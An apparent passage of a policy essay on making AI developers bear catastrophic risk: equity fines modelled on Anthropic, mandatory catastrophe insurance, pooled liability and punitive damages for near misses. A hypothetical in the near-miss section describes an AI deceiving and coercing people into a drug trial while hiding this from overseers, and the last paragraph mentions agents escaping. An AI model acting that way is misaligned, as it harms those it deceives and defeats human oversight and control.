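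In September, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. A company's wealth would limit the fines it could pay, but would not limit the monitoring.

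### How a fine paid in shares works

Coffee's best-known answer to the trap is the equity fine, which a company pays by issuing new shares to a fund for crime victims. The court works out the fine needed to deter the offence, then orders the company to issue shares worth that amount at the share price from before the charges became public. The fund can sell the shares when it expects the best return.

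In his example, a company has 9 million shares and the court orders it to issue 1 million more. The fund then owns a tenth of the company. If the company is worth $90 million, each share falls from $10 to $9, and the existing shareholders lose $9 million between them. The company loses no cash, so it has no new reason to lay off workers or default on its debts. Coffee hoped judges would therefore be more willing to impose large fines, which would reduce nullification.

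An equity fine can also be larger than a cash fine because a company's market value includes the profits investors expect it to make. The company cannot pay a cash fine out of profits it has not made, and banks are reluctant to lend against them. But it can hand over shares, which entitle the fund to part of its future profits, including any the offence continues to produce.

Coffee thought this mattered most for young, fast-growing companies, which may have little cash and few assets to borrow against even though investors value them highly. A large cash fine is no threat to them, and Coffee suspected this tempted some of them to break the law. The startup with $500 million could not pay a $1 billion fine for hiding a test result. If investors valued it at $10 billion, though, a court could collect the $1 billion by ordering it to issue one new share for every nine existing ones. But the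 court would have to estimate the value of a startup whose shares do not trade on an exchange, and the fund might struggle to sell the shares.

Coffee expected critics to say that equity fines would deprive risky industries of capital. He answered that cash fines drain more capital, and that few companies at the time raised money by issuing shares. The second answer is out of date for AI. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who feared an equity fine would pay less for such shares. Coffee would welcome some of this effect, because he wanted companies with poor safeguards to pay more for capital before they broke the law. He trusted professional analysts to identify those companies, which may be difficult when the evidence is in unpublished test results.

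Coffee argued that equity fines are constitutional because states can already revoke a company's charter for serious misconduct, so they can surely impose a milder penalty. He also answered those who might call the fines creeping nationalisation. He pointed out that companies short of cash already settle lawsuits by issuing shares, and in 2022 he added that the fund's trustee would have to diversify its holdings and so would not run the company for long. Scotland and Australia have studied the idea, but he knew of no step towards it in the United States and did not expect one.

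It is also unclear how much large investors would do to prevent offences. Institutions such as pension funds and asset managers own over 70% of the shares in large American companies, and together they could replace a company's executives. But Coffee concedes that they gain little from watching any one company, because they own shares in so many. The equity fine spreads the loss so widely that few shareholders may lose enough to act.

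### What an equity fine could take from an AI developer

Suppose a company is worth *V* and has *N* shares. If it issues *n* new shares, the fund owns *n*/(*N* + *n*) of the company. For that stake to be worth *F*, the company must issue

*n* = *N* × *F*/(*V* − *F*)

new shares. As *F* approaches *V*, the number grows without limit, because the old shareholders always keep some fraction of the company. At its valuation of $1.5 trillion and $83 a share, Anthropic has about 18 billion shares.

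| Value transferred | New shares | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 243 million | 1.3% |
| $125 billion | 1.6 billion | 8.3% |
| $750 billion | 18 billion | 50% |
| $1.35 trillion | 162 billion | 90% |
| $1.485 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 99% |

The largest fine Anthropic could pay in shares is about seven times the cash it could have on hand, which would make a real difference in deterring it from hiding test results. But no number of shares could cover the $16 trillion cost of a Covid-sized pandemic.

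The table's figures also hold only if the company keeps its value. If Anthropic issued the fund a 10% stake at the old price and the company then lost 90% of its value, the stake would be worth $15 billion instead of $150 billion. If victims won damages larger than the company's total assets, the shares would be worth nothing, because creditors are paid before shareholders. An equity fine is therefore most useful for misconduct that is discovered before a disaster.

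### Founders who cannot lose a vote

Coffee also expected equity fines to make managers fear a takeover. A hostile bidder could buy the fund's block of shares, take over the company and replace its managers. That risk would give senior managers a reason to stop their subordinates from breaking the law.

That threat would be weak at Anthropic. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and Lichtenberg reports that issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The fund could not outvote that share on those matters even if it owned nearly all the shares on sale to the public. Another single share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of the board. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

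The founders' control has some limits. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. They lose their share of the vote once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. But a fine would not trigger either condition.

Similar arrangements are common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* mentions Musk's SpaceX as another company whose founder has extra voting power.

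A law creating equity fines could try to give the fund extra votes too. But at Anthropic, that might weaken a structure meant to protect safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested people who help balance profit against the public interest. Coffee blamed some corporate crime on shareholders' demand for quick profits, and founders who cannot lose a vote are freer to resist that demand.

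An equity fine that gave the fund a tenth of Anthropic would still cost each co-founder about $2 billion at the November share price, without adjusting for the shares they have pledged to give away. The fine would therefore give them a financial reason to prevent misconduct, even though it could not remove them from their jobs.

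## Making developers pay before a disaster through insurance, pooled liability and damages for near misses

If courts will never collect the full cost of a disaster afterwards, in cash or shares, the law can try to charge the developer for the risk beforehand.

In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion released a model early because doing so gained it $100 million and added only $40 million to the damages it expected to pay. Suppose the law made the developer insure against the full $125 billion disaster. An insurer that understood the risk would raise the premium by at least the $250 million of added expected harm, so the developer would wait.

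### How insurance could make a developer more careful

The law would have to make this insurance compulsory, because a developer has no reason to pay for cover against losses that bankruptcy would spare it. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably also needs liability to work. If victims cannot win in court, the insurer has no claims to pay and little reason to charge for the risk.

An insurer that must pay for accidents has good reason to prevent them. It can charge careful developers less, inspect their work, insist on safety measures, and refuse to pay if a developer was grossly negligent. American car insurers went further and jointly funded an institute that rates how well cars withstand crashes.

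Moral hazard could undo these benefits. Suppose the developer buys a $20 billion policy at a premium that does not depend on how well it tests its models. The insurer would pay for all of a $20 billion accident, so the developer would have less financial reason to prevent one than it had without insurance. Trout finds in studies of pollution insurance that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills seems to have reduced the harm.

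### What insurers will not cover

Trout reports that the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are worth a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several, which is why he sets the ceiling at $20 billion. Coverage of that size would not stop the early release in the example. Releasing early would raise the developer's own expected loss by $40 million and a fair premium by another $40 million, and the $80 million total is less than the $100 million gain.

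Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most of the harm AI has done so far, such as chatbots' false statements and copyright violations. But Trout thinks these policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes involving warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for any single error to far less than the policy's total.

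Insurers are now withdrawing from smaller AI risks too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face.

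### A narrow mandate

A law that only required AI companies to buy insurance might therefore achieve little. If it required about $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms, Trout expects insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. Google and Microsoft would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little independence from it.

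Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance against named catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. The law would forbid the usual exclusions and captive insurers, which developers own themselves, and would accept only insurers with high ratings for financial strength. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars at 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.5% or less for typical cyber insurance. He expects nobody to offer cover much above $500 million.

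He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would force the insurance industry to offer pooled cover, at a higher price. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. It would also have more reason to pay for safety research, because it would have no competitors to copy the results.

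But a sole insurer might also want to keep safety standards low. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so higher standards would expose every company it insures to more claims. For this reason, Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability, which counts against Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence.

A $2 billion policy would cover less than 2% of the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Such a policy would barely change how much a company as rich as Anthropic could lose, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and safety conditions.

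### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model is American nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, which insurers would not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to insure themselves up to a limit and had the government cover losses above it. Insurers pooled their money in American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect plants and charges higher premiums for those with poor ratings.

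The insurers seem to have judged the risk well. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

But the government also regulated the plants strictly, so the safety record does not show how much the insurers contributed. Insurers were far less successful with terrorism. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, they typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or sharply raised their prices. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes fairly well once they know they are covering them. He suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, though they could still miss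 some.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed a version of the nuclear arrangement for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance. He doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make them more careful. But he later estimated that commercial insurers could cover only a tenth of that amount.

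Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the comparison with nuclear power. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public still has some protection when the law limits the operator's liability. Weil wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

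### The warning from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that AI insurance is more likely to resemble cyber insurance, which in its view did little to make companies more secure. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

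Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and customers and brokers resisted anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes kept details of which safeguards had failed out of the records in case they came up in court, so insurers did not always learn them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers in such markets help customers limit their liability without reducing the risk. They expect insurers to find AI harder still, since experts agree even less about which safeguards work.

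Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI models are also much cheaper to stress-test than nuclear plants. He argues that even if insurers cannot judge how careful a developer is, they can charge it more as its operations grow, which would discourage it from deploying models too widely.

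However, a premium based on a developer's size would be almost the same whether or not the developer finished its safety tests, so it would do little to prevent the early release in the example. A mutual might do better, because its members could not threaten to switch to a less intrusive insurer. Both sides support laws such as California's SB 53, whose reporting rules could give insurers some of the kind of data they lacked when insuring against cyber attacks.

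### What happened when Texas made oil producers insure

The best measured case is the Texas oil and gas industry, where bankruptcy let small producers escape cleanup costs. A 2001 law made them post bonds, which guarantee that money will be available if the producer does not pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers price these bonds based on a producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

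Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the regulator had assigned the renewal months, producers could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare the output of producers with and without bonds in the same month. For safety, he mainly compared the years before and after the change.

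Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, compared with 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth hardly changed. Departing producers left 65% fewer abandoned wells for each site they had operated, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. Output fell by about 5% among the smaller producers, but larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production.

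The blowout figure is the least certain because it comes from statewide totals, which other changes could have affected. With Louisiana as a comparison, blowouts fell by 51%. The result for abandoned wells is more certain because a similar comparison with Louisiana hardly changed the estimate.

The study is good evidence that requiring companies to insure can reduce harm, but the sums were tiny by the standards of AI. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, now lists bonds of $25,000 to $250,000 for operators on land. Insurers could also judge drillers by their records, whereas no developer has a record of AI catastrophes. Some of the improvement came from closing the worst small producers, which would help less with AI if the largest developers build the most dangerous models.

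Producers have also avoided cleanup costs by transferring their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A developer might similarly move a risky model into a poorly funded subsidiary, so an insurance law would have to require full cover for the model no matter who owned it.

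### Making rivals pay the rest

If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the developer with $20 billion caused the $125 billion disaster, the others would owe $105 billion, and one with a 30% share would pay $31.5 billion.

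Friedman borrowed the idea of pooled liability from American insurance, where state schemes make other insurers help pay a failed insurer's claims. He hopes pooling would lead AI developers to watch each other, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling their models.

A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the developer had used up its own money. That should keep the scheme from making the developer less careful, but it would not make the developer more careful. The developer in the example would still face only $40 million in expected damages for releasing early, so any improvement would have to come from its rivals.

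Friedman also considers making rivals pay before a developer goes bankrupt, because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the developer's technology. The developer might then have to repay its rivals over time and lose access to government grants. He adds that his scheme would shift the costs that a bankrupt developer can't pay from the public to companies better placed to put pressure on a reckless rival.

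The nuclear industry offers some evidence that peer pressure can work. Members of its mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. According to Trout, when one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. AI developers may be less willing to let rivals inspect them, because they compete directly and have valuable secrets to protect.

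Another weakness is that the formula sets payments by computing power, model size and revenue, none of which falls when a developer finishes a safety test. A careful developer would therefore owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would therefore pay each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

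That would charge the developer for the whole risk only if an accident like this was certain to happen. If it might have got away without one, the award has to be larger. Let *q* be the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the harm that no court could collect, and *s* the chance of a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The punitive damages should then be

*D* = *qL*/*s*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in uncollectible harm, or $1 billion in expected harm. If a payable accident of the same kind has a 10% chance, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each such accident to match that expected harm. The table shows how the required damages change with the chance of a payable accident, assuming that a court always holds the developer liable and ignoring ordinary compensation.

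| Chance of a payable accident | Punitive damages needed | Expected cost to a developer with $200 billion | Expected cost to a developer with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $200 million | $5 million |

The award can exceed the developer's wealth. A startup with $5 billion could not pay a $10 billion award, so it would again face a version of Coffee's trap, in which the chance of a payable accident replaces the chance of conviction. The richer developer would face the trap too if payable accidents were rare enough.

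Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grew. A developer that could neither buy enough cover nor raise the capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. This might help the startup, because a $10 billion award is at least within the limits of commercial insurance. But some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule.

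The rules on punitive damages would probably have to change as well. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove after an AI accident. Judges are also reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation, and in the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not, and that state courts can relax the requirement of malice or recklessness. He would prefer legislation, because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to build.

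The parties would also dispute the probabilities. In the illustration, the award would be $1 billion if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and $100 billion if it put the chance at 1 in 100. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can learn from how the system failed. That is a fair reply to those who prefer regulation, but a jury can learn little from a single failure about how often a much worse one would happen.

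Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the developer cut the chance of an accident small enough to pay for from 10% to 1%, while the award stayed at $10 billion. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, even though a catastrophe was as likely as before. Weil concedes that this could happen, and that his proposal would work badly if small accidents seldom came before large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem but offers no evidence against them. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that warnings do occur. But a developer could respond to such an incident by closing one escape route without making its models less likely to look for another.
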